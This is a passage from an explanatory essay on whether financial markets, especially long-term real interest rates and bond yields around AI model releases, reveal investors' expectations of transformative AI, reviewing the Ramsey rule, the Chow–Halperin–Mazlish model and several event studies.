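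Nobody has found the people whose knowledge moved the price. Company insiders reported no trades that day. Everyone who sold Morton Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading suspension avoided a total of only about $114,000 in losses. Someone who bought shares in the three companies not at fault as they fell and sold at the close would have made about $24,000, a return of 0.5% on a day when the Dow Jones index gained more than 1%. Brokers on the exchange floor may have inferred which company was responsible from who was selling. Blose, Bornkamp, Brier and colleagues (1996) studied the same shares in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* and concluded, more cautiously, that the market identified Morton Thiokol within days.

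The period before the launch is more relevant to AI. NASA had worried about the seals since at least 1982, Morton Thiokol had asked an engineering conference for help with them three months earlier, and its engineers recommended a postponement on the morning of the launch. Maloney and Mulherin found no sign of this in the share price or in bets against the company. Traders may have known nothing, or the price may have reflected the warning too slightly for outsiders to notice. If the engineers' fears added five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the company 12% of its value, a fully informed price would have been only 0.6% lower, and the shares typically moved by nearly 2% a day.

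### Betting on the weather

Both of those stories became famous because the market turned out to be right, but markets before 1914 and in early 2020 missed a coming catastrophe. *Market expectations of a warming climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2021) is a fairer test, because it looks at two decades of prices for the same kind of bet.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sells contracts whose value depends on the temperature at particular airports. A summer contract is based on a month's total of cooling degree days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F. A day that averages 85°F adds 20 to the total. Each degree day is worth $20, so somebody who buys a July contract at 300 makes $600 if the month ends at 330. Energy companies and insurers use the contracts to protect themselves against unusual weather, which gives everyone a reason to trade despite Milgrom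 and Stokey's theorem.

Schlenker and Taylor used prices from the fourth week before each month began. Weather forecasts are useless that far ahead, so these prices show what traders considered normal for the time of year. Between 2001 and 2020, the price of a summer month in eight American cities rose by about 2.4 degree days a year. Measured temperatures rose by about 3, a statistically insignificant difference, and climate models predicted a similar trend. Where cities and months differed, prices followed the models more closely than they followed past measurements. The one exception was that traders came to expect colder Februaries in the north-east, which the older models didn't predict but newer research on Arctic air did.

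The February result is less secure than the rest, because a search through many months and regions will turn up some odd patterns by chance. Trading was also thin. In about half the observations, the price didn't change during the week in question, though leaving these out made little difference to the trend. The most serious limit is that the prices reflected expectations for only a few weeks ahead, as BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out. A trader could therefore learn to expect slightly warmer summers each year and still reject every forecast for 2080.

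### What a forecast of transformative AI lacks

The successful cases share several features, and the table compares them with the case of AI.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | Asset tied to the fact | Time until the fact affected its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, 1954 | Weapons scientists, officials and probably suppliers | Shares in a small lithium producer | Weeks or months |
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol | Shares in four contractors | Hours |
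| Weather contracts | Climate scientists, who published it | Contracts that pay according to temperature | One to two months |
| Transformative AI | Perhaps laboratory staff, in part | None that pays only if it arrives | Years or decades |

Each successful bet was on a narrow fact. A trader who knew about the booster seals could sell one company's shares and buy another's, and the effects of most things that moved both prices, such as the state of the economy, would cancel out. Transformative AI would affect almost every asset at once. The price of a thirty-year bond also depends on inflation, government deficits and the age of the population, so a trader who is right about AI can still lose money on the bond.

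Insiders in the two cases also have different kinds of knowledge. A Morton Thiokol engineer who knew that the seals failed in the cold could easily see that this was bad for the company. An engineer at an AI laboratory may know that the next model is excellent at programming, but whether it will raise world growth to 30% a year also depends on factories, laws and research, and nobody has settled that question. Markets can combine what different people know, but some of the knowledge needed here may be knowledge that nobody has.

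Weather traders also find out every month whether they were right. Those who ignored warming lost money repeatedly, and could change their minds or go out of business. Nobody has collected on a correct bet that economic growth would rise tenfold, so experience hasn't weeded out people who judge that question badly.

In other respects AI is an easier case than these. The American government bond market is far bigger than the market in weather contracts, and a trader who understands it better than others can make much more money. The wait also depends on the forecast. If transformative AI were two years away, the wait would be closer to that of lithium investors in 1954 than to that of someone betting on the climate of 2080. Chow and colleagues also argue that real interest rates have tended to be higher before decades of faster growth. If so, bond traders have shown some foresight over long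 periods, though never about growth near 30%.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when one person can expect to do better than established institutions. It distinguishes three ideas that people confuse when they make the common argument that a price must be right because nobody is getting rich by betting against it.

A price is **efficient** if you can't predict which way it will move. One example is the price of one large company's shares relative to another's over the next few months. Thousands of professionals compete to predict it, and any of them can bet in either direction.

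A system is **inexploitable** if you can't profit from its mistakes, even when you can see them. The housing market is an example. If optimistic buyers bid up house prices in a city, a sceptic can refuse to buy, but she can't easily borrow a house, sell it and buy it back after prices fall. So prices can stay too high even when many people know they are.

A system is **adequate** if it doesn't leave obvious ways of doing good unused. Yudkowsky expects medicine to be adequate at least in extreme cases. He thinks there is probably no well-known way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each that nobody is using. He is much less confident about opportunities that cost more, because doctors, researchers and funders may each have good reasons to do something else.

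A calm market is evidence against a forecast only if the market is efficient, meaning that its prices reflect what informed people know. A market that offers no easy profits is inexploitable, but its prices can still be badly wrong. The market for long-term bonds is less efficient than the market for large companies' shares but more efficient than the market for houses. Unlike a house, a government bond is easy to bet against, but a trader who does so because of AI may have to keep paying for the bet for years. This is one of the costs that economists call limits to arbitrage.

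The theory of efficient markets offers even less reason to trust a finance ministry's judgement. If its officials plan for 2% growth when they should allow for the possibility of 30% growth, traders cannot buy and sell the plan to profit from the error. An official who sees the mistake may gain nothing by correcting it. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns reformers against assuming they can win just by doing better at the thing they care about. The official might have the better forecast and still lose the argument to a colleague who wants to spend the money on hospitals this year.

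## What interest rates would look like if investors expected transformative AI

Long-term bond yields may be a better guide to informed opinion about AI than a finance ministry's plans, but only if we know how much yields would change if investors expected transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated this change using a textbook rule for calculating interest rates from expected growth and the risk of death.

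The three have revised their work several times without changing the central argument. Their November 2023 draft also discussed the prices of shares, land and commodities. By December 2024 they had narrowed the paper to interest rates and renamed it *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the title it still had in 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the 2026 version also shows that uncertainty about AI could lower rates, and its appendix lists models in which faster growth doesn't raise them. The figures people usually quote come from the original forum post.

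### The Ramsey rule

Suppose you are deciding whether to lend somebody $100 for a year. Next year's money is worth less to you than this year's for two reasons. You would rather have things sooner, and if you are going to be richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to you then. The Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the chance of dying before the money comes back), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling your consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to you if σ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if σ is 2.

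To derive the rule, write the value of an extra dollar to somebody who consumes C as C^(−σ). Lending a dollar costs you C₀^(−σ) this year. Next year you get 1 + r dollars, each worth C₁^(−σ), and you divide by 1 + ρ because you are impatient. The loan is just worth making when

C₀^(−σ) = (1 + r) × C₁^(−σ) / (1 + ρ)

Since C₁ is (1 + g) times C₀, this becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ, which is close to r = ρ + σg when the rates are small.

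Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, which are common choices. The real interest rate is then 3% if everybody is certain that growth will be 2%, and 31% if everybody is certain that it will be 30%. A lender who will be 30% richer next year values a dollar received then at 77 cents today, so she needs $1.30 back for every dollar she lends, plus about a cent for her impatience.

People can borrow only if others lend. If everybody wants to spend next year's wealth now, the economy still produces only this year's output, so the interest rate has to rise until people are content to wait. Companies also push the rate up when they borrow to build data centres. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentioned a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta and thought that such borrowing was probably raising rates already.

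Extinction risk raises the real interest rate through ρ. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out within the year, lenders need about $111 back for every $100 to break even, so the real rate rises by about 11 percentage points even if expected growth stays the same.

Long-term rates respond to events many years away, because a 30-year rate is roughly the average of the one-year rates people expect over those 30 years. If everybody knew that growth would be 2% for twenty years and 30% for the next ten, the 30-year real rate would already be about 12%, while the ten-year rate would still be 3%.

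### When nobody knows the date

No investor can be certain of 30% growth, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI might or might not arrive in any given year. They took the probabilities from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The smoothed forecast gives a 2% chance a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If the AI arrives, it has a 15% chance of killing everybody and an 85% chance of raising growth from 1.8% to 30%. The model's 30-year real interest rate is 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities, compared with 2.8% without any prospect of such AI.

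The increase is only three points, even though these probabilities make transformative AI more likely than not by 2052, because a bond is most valuable to its owner in futures where she is poor. If a bond pays $1 in thirty years and AI has killed everybody by then, the dollar is worth nothing. If aligned AI instead arrived ten years before the payment, people are nearly fourteen times as rich as when it arrived, and with σ at 1 a dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. A buyer therefore cares mostly about futures in which transformative AI has not arrived by the payment date.

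Cotra's probabilities leave about a 37% chance of reaching 2052 without it. If we treat the bond as worthless in all the other futures, the rate that a buyer needs is given by

1 + r = (1.01 × 1.018) / 0.37^(1/30) ≈ 1.063

The model also gives this 6.3% rate when AI is certain to be unaligned, and a rate of 5.8% when it is certain to be aligned. The rates are close because a bond's owner would have almost no use for the money in either case, being dead or already rich. The two cases differ much only if aligned AI arrives so soon before the bond pays that people haven't had time to grow rich. An observer can therefore use interest rates to judge whether investors expect transformative AI without deciding whether it will be safe, but can't tell from a high rate whether investors are hopeful or frightened.

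By the same calculation, each extra 1% chance per year of transformative AI adds about one percentage point to the 30-year real rate. A 50% chance that it arrives within five years is about 13% a year. If that annual chance stays constant, there is a 1 in 64 chance that it will not arrive within thirty years. In the model, this forecast adds 13.0 points to the rate.

### Where real yields have been

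At the end of 2022, shortly before the forum post appeared, 10-year and 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds both yielded 1.6%. The 30-year yield had started the year at −0.4%. On 31 March 2026 Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range.

The table compares these yields with the model's predictions. The model's prediction for a world without transformative AI, 2.8%, was already above the actual yield in 2022, so the last column adds the model's predicted increases to 1.6% instead.

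| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate | Predicted rate, starting from 2.8% | Predicted rate, starting from 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 points | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points | 15.8% | 14.6% |

If the model is right, investors in 2022 gave very little weight to the shortest timelines, and they still did in March 2026. A 30-year real rate of 14% would be extraordinary, since real rates never rose above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years and not particularly likely even within 30 to 50 years.

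The table is much less useful for judging longer timelines, because the answer depends on what the rate would have been without AI. If that is 2.8%, the yield of 2.75% implies that investors see no chance of transformative AI. If it is 1.6%, the same yield implies a chance of about 20% by 2043, but only if expectations about AI account for the entire rise since 2022. The paper attributes the two-point rise during 2022 mainly to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A 10% chance by 2043 would add only half a point, which is too little to detect in a yield that moved by two points in one year for other reasons.

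The level of interest rates that the model predicts is unreliable because bond prices depend on much besides growth and impatience. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. A buyer who paid £100 and held it to maturity would get back about £30 in purchasing power. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the Ramsey rule would explain this yield only if buyers expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for half a century. Chow and colleagues accept that their model puts rates too high, and note that adding other influences, such as saving against bad times, would lower them. They rely on the size of the predicted increase rather than on the level.

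Yields also include some compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, use models that try to remove this compensation to estimate the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of the American natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They couldn't trace this rise to news about AI, government deficits or monetary policy, and they call it a puzzle.

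Professional forecasters have also become only a little more optimistic. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The real interest rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%. If bond traders think similarly, an ordinary improvement in productivity could explain some of the rise in yields.

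### Do rates follow expected growth?

The Ramsey rule is a theory about how people save, and economists have had trouble confirming it with data. Andrews and Farboodi list several earlier studies that found only a modest relationship between growth and real interest rates, or a negative one. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues blame this partly on poor measurement. Most researchers had estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can mislead when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, for example, American prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected inflation of only 2.7%.

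They also warn against mixing short and long periods. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, high real rates cause low growth for a year or two. Over decades, they argue, high expected growth causes high real rates. A study that used short-term rates could find the first effect and miss the second.

Their own evidence begins with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When the ten-year real yield was high, economic growth over the next ten years tended to be high too. For the United States and Britain, they found the same pattern over 15 and 20 years. This suggests that investors anticipated growth and demanded higher rates because of it. When they took their fitted line "far too seriously", as they put it, the American yield at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade.

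The number of points on the charts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The ten years from the end of 2000 and the ten from the end of 2001 share nine years of growth, so they are almost the same observation. The four countries' records together contain only about ten non-overlapping decades, and a boom or recession often affects all four at once. Populations were also ageing over the same period, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates.

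Their second source is a set of ten-year growth and inflation forecasts for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the figure was only about 0.2 points. Expected growth explained between a fifth and just over a quarter of the variation in real rates in the first group and 1% in the second. They attribute the weaker result partly to emerging markets, where the risks of inflation and government default make real rates hard to measure.

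They trust changes over time more than levels. When forecasters in a country became more optimistic about growth, its real rate usually rose, by an average of 0.53 percentage points for each additional point of expected growth. This figure is σ in the Ramsey rule. If σ is 0.53 instead of 1, certain growth of 30% would give a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, which is still far above anything in the data.

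It is unclear whether these results can be extrapolated to growth near 30%, since no country in the sample had expected growth that high. The analysis also left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or real rates by more than three points, because its measures are unreliable in turbulent times. Most of the results remained statistically significant when these cases were put back. But even the largest revisions in the sample are tiny compared with the one that transformative AI would require.

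None of this establishes that expected growth causes higher rates. A planned test of causation was to use announcements of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The introduction to the 2023 draft lists this test among the results that confirm the theory, but the section for it contains only the words "In progress." The December 2024 abstract still claims a causal effect but mentions only the comparisons between countries.

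The American productivity boom of the 1990s also supports their case. Real interest rates rose during the boom, as the financial writer Matthew Klein points out in his newsletter, The Overshoot. They also started from a meaningfully higher level than recent yields.

### Does the prospect of death reduce saving?

Researchers cannot measure how the risk of human extinction has changed over time, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how it affects interest rates. They instead used research on people whose life expectancy had changed.

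Two of the studies come from Malawi. In the first, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in the places where it became available, and people there saved more and spent more on education. In the second, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs.

Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learned later. Americans who are pessimistic about their own survival also save less, even after researchers control for income, education and attitudes to risk.

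These studies support the assumption that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But a few people saving less won't raise a country's interest rate, because others can lend in their place. The studies could understate the effect of expecting extinction, because a dying parent may still save for her children, while extinction would leave nobody to inherit. They could also overstate it, because someone who learns that he carries the Huntington's gene is far more certain of his fate than an investor who has read about unaligned AI.

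Fear of nuclear war should be a closer parallel, but two accounts of that research by the same authors conflict. According to the forum post, people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. The 2023 draft reports that Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war saved more, and that only a comparison of 19 countries linked greater fear to less saving.

The theory gives no clear prediction for how the risk of nuclear war would affect interest rates, because many people might survive. Survivors would be poor and would badly need their savings, so people who expect a war have a reason to save more now. Economists call this precautionary saving, and it lowers interest rates. Expecting an AI catastrophe that ruined most people without killing them could also lower rates, so the model's figures for unaligned AI apply only if it kills everybody.

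### When growth would leave rates low

Precautionary saving also matters when people expect AI to bring growth but don't know how much. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

V is the variance of growth. Suppose σ is 1 and news about AI makes investors so uncertain that the standard deviation of annual growth is 15 percentage points. The last term then lowers the real rate by about 1.1 points, enough to cancel a 1.1-point rise in expected growth. If the same news raises expected growth only modestly, rates could stay the same or even fall.

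Chow and colleagues answer that a large chance of 30% growth would overwhelm such effects. They tested one version by adding a 20% chance that growth falls to zero by 2053. With that change, Cotra's timelines raised the 30-year real rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of about 3.

Another exception concerns what people would buy with their new wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the argument because "economic growth" is not a single thing. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new products can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. If you thought AI would invent a treatment that added fifty healthy years to your life, you might save everything you could to pay for it. Rates would then stay low even if investors expected explosive growth, though they would still rise if investors expected extinction. The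 same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everybody else's, because growth that makes everyone richer leaves their relative positions unchanged.

If only a few people gained from AI, everyone else might keep saving as before, and rates might not rise. Chow and colleagues argue that rates would still rise if the wealthy expected to gain, because the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices. They add that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting most of the economy. Maresca also finds higher rates when households compete for wealth before AI arrives, but other economists have built models in which unequal gains lower rates.

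Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. In a February 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said he expected AI to push rates up and had modestly raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. Both were discussing a productivity boom much smaller than the 30% growth in Chow and colleagues' model. Halperin himself told the Mercatus Center that it would be hard to infer even 5% growth from interest rates.

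### Why not look at share prices?

In an appendix to their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give four reasons for using real interest rates, rather than the share prices of AI companies, to judge whether investors expect transformative AI.

The main argument for using real interest rates rather than share prices to judge what investors expect is that AI could cause extinction, which would make shares worthless. If investors expected transformative AI sooner but also thought it more dangerous, the hope of higher profits and the fear of extinction could cancel out in share prices, whereas both would raise real interest rates.

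They also doubt that the companies that build transformative AI would keep the profits. At the time, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and a government might take over any company that developed such powerful technology. It is also unclear which shares to watch, because a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange could build it first.

The last reason is that faster growth can lower share prices. In the simplest model of share prices, as in the earlier example, a share with a dividend of $2, a required return of 7% and expected growth of 5% is worth $100. Now suppose that expected growth in dividends and in everybody's consumption rises to 6%. By the Ramsey rule, the required return rises by σ points:

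- If σ is 0.5, the required return is 7.5% and the share is worth $133.
- If σ is 1, the required return is 8% and the share is still worth $100.
- If σ is 2, the required return is 9% and the share is worth only $67.

Economists haven't settled which case is realistic. They usually discuss the question in terms of 1/σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The arithmetic shows that growth lowers share prices when this elasticity is below one, although both the forum appendix and the 2023 draft state that this happens when it is above one. The draft's own example is consistent with the arithmetic, because it cites a study of mortgage borrowers that estimated an elasticity of 0.1 and adds that share prices would then fall strongly on news of faster growth.

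A commenter whose earlier tweet Chow and colleagues had cited defended shares in chip makers. He argued that even if AI raises the return investors require on all shares, it should still raise the price of chip makers' shares relative to the rest. Most large chip makers are publicly traded, and they sell to whichever laboratory is ahead. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year. Chow and colleagues had calculated a similar return, 162%, for a triple-leveraged bet against long-term government bonds if interest rates rose by three percentage points.

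Comparing chip makers' share prices with those of other companies avoids much of the discount-rate problem. But a chip maker's shares can double because investors expect a few years of excellent sales, even if they expect the world economy to grow by 3% a year. The comparison also can't show whether investors fear extinction. Real interest rates are a better measure in both respects, because a boom in chip sales alone would hardly move them and fear of extinction should raise them. Their main disadvantage is that inflation, government borrowing and central banks also move them, so only a large change in expectations about AI would stand out.

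## What bond and share prices have done since 2022

Economists have run event studies of bond prices around AI news to look for smaller changes in what investors expect from AI. Inflation figures and budget deals also move prices on the same days, but their effects should roughly cancel out over many events if their timing is unrelated to AI.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi used the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major versions of their main models. There were 30 such dates between the launches of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and 16 of them fell in 2025. They chose these laboratories because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare the answers of competing models.

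They mainly studied government bonds. Unlike a share, a government bond pays the same whether AI companies prosper or fail, so a change in its price should mainly reflect how much investors value having money in the future.

From 30 trading days before an AI release to 30 trading days after it, yields fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities. A fall of that size adds about 1% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years. Investors in an efficient market shouldn't be able to foresee such gains, so if AI caused the falls, the releases must have repeatedly surprised them in the same direction.

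Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. News may have leaked, since the laboratories often let outsiders try a model early. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But the early fall could also mean that something unrelated to the release moved yields.

To judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of progress, the two economists also used Metaculus, a website whose members forecast future events. One question asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system, which would have to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

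### Could the falls be chance?

Bond yields move a lot anyway, so with only thirty releases, chance movements could look like an effect. A permutation test checks for this by picking 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as there were real releases, and measuring how yields moved around them. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect on yields, so a small p-value is evidence against chance as the explanation.

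But laboratories don't choose their release dates at random. One may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one. A time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real release dates and shifting the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Each release is then matched with yields from the wrong dates. The test needs many months of data after each release, so the economists had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

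These tests covered twelve series of yields, and with so many tests, one might appear significant by chance. The p-values in the table are corrected for this. A 15-day window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

| Releases | Test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
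| 17 with earlier forecasts | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and marginally significant if it is below 0.10. For all 30 releases together, the 15-day results are significant or marginally significant, and the 30-day results are neither. The claim that yields stayed lower for six weeks rests on the 30-day windows, so it is the weaker part of the finding. The correction also doesn't allow for trying two window lengths. Doubling the smaller p-value for each test does, and gives 0.078 and 0.16.

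The evidence for the 17 releases with earlier forecasts is stronger. Still, comparing a significant result for 17 events with an insignificant one for 13 could be misleading, because the smaller group gives a noisier estimate. A third test avoids this by ranking all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and checking whether yields moved in the same order. They did in the 15-day windows, with a corrected p-value of 0.003, but in the 30-day windows the p-value was 0.441.

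The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 sent investors rushing into government bonds, and OpenAI released GPT-4 four days later. Leaving out the GPT-4 release, or any other single date, made little difference to the result. When the economists removed two or three dates, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but for some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant. At longer maturities, the falls also remained when the economists controlled for economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news.

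The length of the windows is harder to defend. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period contains fewer than 900. Most days therefore belong to several windows, and the regression has to divide each day's movement among several releases. This works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up.

### Shorter windows

Christensen and Rudebusch repeated the exercise with three-day windows and 26 release dates up to September 2025. They followed the same list but corrected the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released on 11 December 2024, according to its own records, not on 30 January 2025.

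The study tried to explain why the natural rate had risen since 2020. Four estimates of this rate rose by an average of 116 basis points from their lowest points in 2020 or 2021. In the three-day windows around AI news, the same estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. The fall was spread fairly evenly over the releases and was at least marginally statistically significant for three of the four estimates. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise.

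The argument for a three-day window is that longer ones pick up too much unrelated news, and that investors with money at stake have every reason to work out quickly what a new model means. The release of R1 by DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, suggests that this can take more than three days. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value on 27 January, a fall that reporters linked to the model. A three-day window around the release would have missed it. Still, yields fell in both the short and the long windows, which is reassuring.

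### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model to itself and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and run or change it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, using 15-day windows.

The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The fall has a p-value of 0.01 or less. The rise is less certain, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some of his checks he couldn't distinguish it from the general trend. Across all releases, the average effect was close to zero.

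This makes it harder to say how AI as a whole has affected yields. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Björkegren also added Mistral, Alibaba and the open models of Google and OpenAI, which may be why his overall result differs.

He found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Mixing open and closed models could hide such a difference if the two move yields in opposite directions, but his estimates for closed models alone were too imprecise to tell.

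It is also unclear why open models would affect yields differently. Large technology firms can pay for much of their investment from profits, but open models might encourage ordinary companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would raise rates. Open models might also spread the gains more widely. Or the two sets of dates may just have coincided with different economic news.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

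The falls are in the wrong direction for the simplest theory, and economists have proposed several explanations.

**Investors may expect slower growth.** In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use, σ is 2, so each percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the real interest rate. The average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases, which is most of a rich country's usual growth. Professional forecasters became more optimistic about American productivity over roughly the same years, which makes this explanation hard to believe.

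**Investors may now think extreme outcomes are less likely.** An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Bond prices don't show which of the two investors expect, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the study, also pointed out. If this were the whole explanation, each release would have cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. Before ChatGPT appeared, investors would then have had to put that chance at nearly 3% a year or more. A 3% chance would have added about three percentage points to long-term real yields, which were only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without it they would have been well below zero.

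The two economists also found a way to test this explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. If investors lower their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome in the next ten years from 10% to 5%, the estimated chance that money paid out then will be of use rises from 90% to 95%. The prices of both kinds of ten-year bond then rise by 5.6%, and the ratio between them doesn't change. But at longer maturities, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so a change in the estimated chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have lowered their forecasts of inflation.

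**Investors may be less certain about the future.** A new technology could make people's future incomes harder to predict, leading them to save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. The same model separates this effect from the others by comparing yields at different maturities, and its results suggest the effect was small. But the model assumes that future consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it could miss a fear that AI will impoverish many people without killing them, which would make safe bonds especially attractive.

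**The gains may go to people who don't buy bonds.** *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Caleb Maresca, 2026) models an economy in which households own different assets and AI shifts wealth towards those who hold risky ones, such as shares. If the people who buy safe bonds live mainly on wages, they may expect to become poorer even while the economy booms.

The Ramsey rule shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the economy grows by 11% a year, σ is 1 and impatience is 1%. If everyone shares the growth equally, the real interest rate is 12%. But if bond buyers expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, they will lend at a real rate of zero.

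In Maresca's model, the safe rate also falls to near zero when growth reaches 11%. The extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. The model therefore predicts a calm bond market when investors expect transformative AI.

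The main question is why shareholders wouldn't borrow. Someone who expects to be several times richer in ten years should be glad to borrow at zero interest and spend the money now, and enough such borrowing would push rates back up. For rates to stay low, shareholders would have to hold back, perhaps because their new wealth is so risky that they don't want debts as well. Chow et al.'s point about the influence of the wealthy on asset prices applies here too.

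**The rich may save their gains.** Andrews and Farboodi take another explanation from the economist Ricardo Caballero. Good AI news makes shares more valuable, and most shares belong to wealthy households, which save a larger part of any extra money than poorer households do. A household with $50 million that gains another $10 million may spend little of it and put some into government bonds. Bond prices then rise and yields fall. Economists call this extra saving a savings glut. Unlike in Maresca's model, nobody has to become poorer, so yields could fall even if almost everybody expected to be better off.

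**Government debt may become safer.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes it easier for the American government to pay its debts. Tax revenue rises with people's incomes, but much government spending depends on the number of old people or on what Congress decides each year. They cite an official estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which is mostly pensions and health care.

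By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary bond yields by about 70 basis points, though they use 101 for the same case in the notes to their article. They found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points in fifteen-day windows around 17 AI releases. Using the figure of 70, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to explain that fall. That change is more believable than the ones the simplest model requires, and it is in the direction good AI news would suggest. The calculation assumes that Congress won't give away the extra revenue, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

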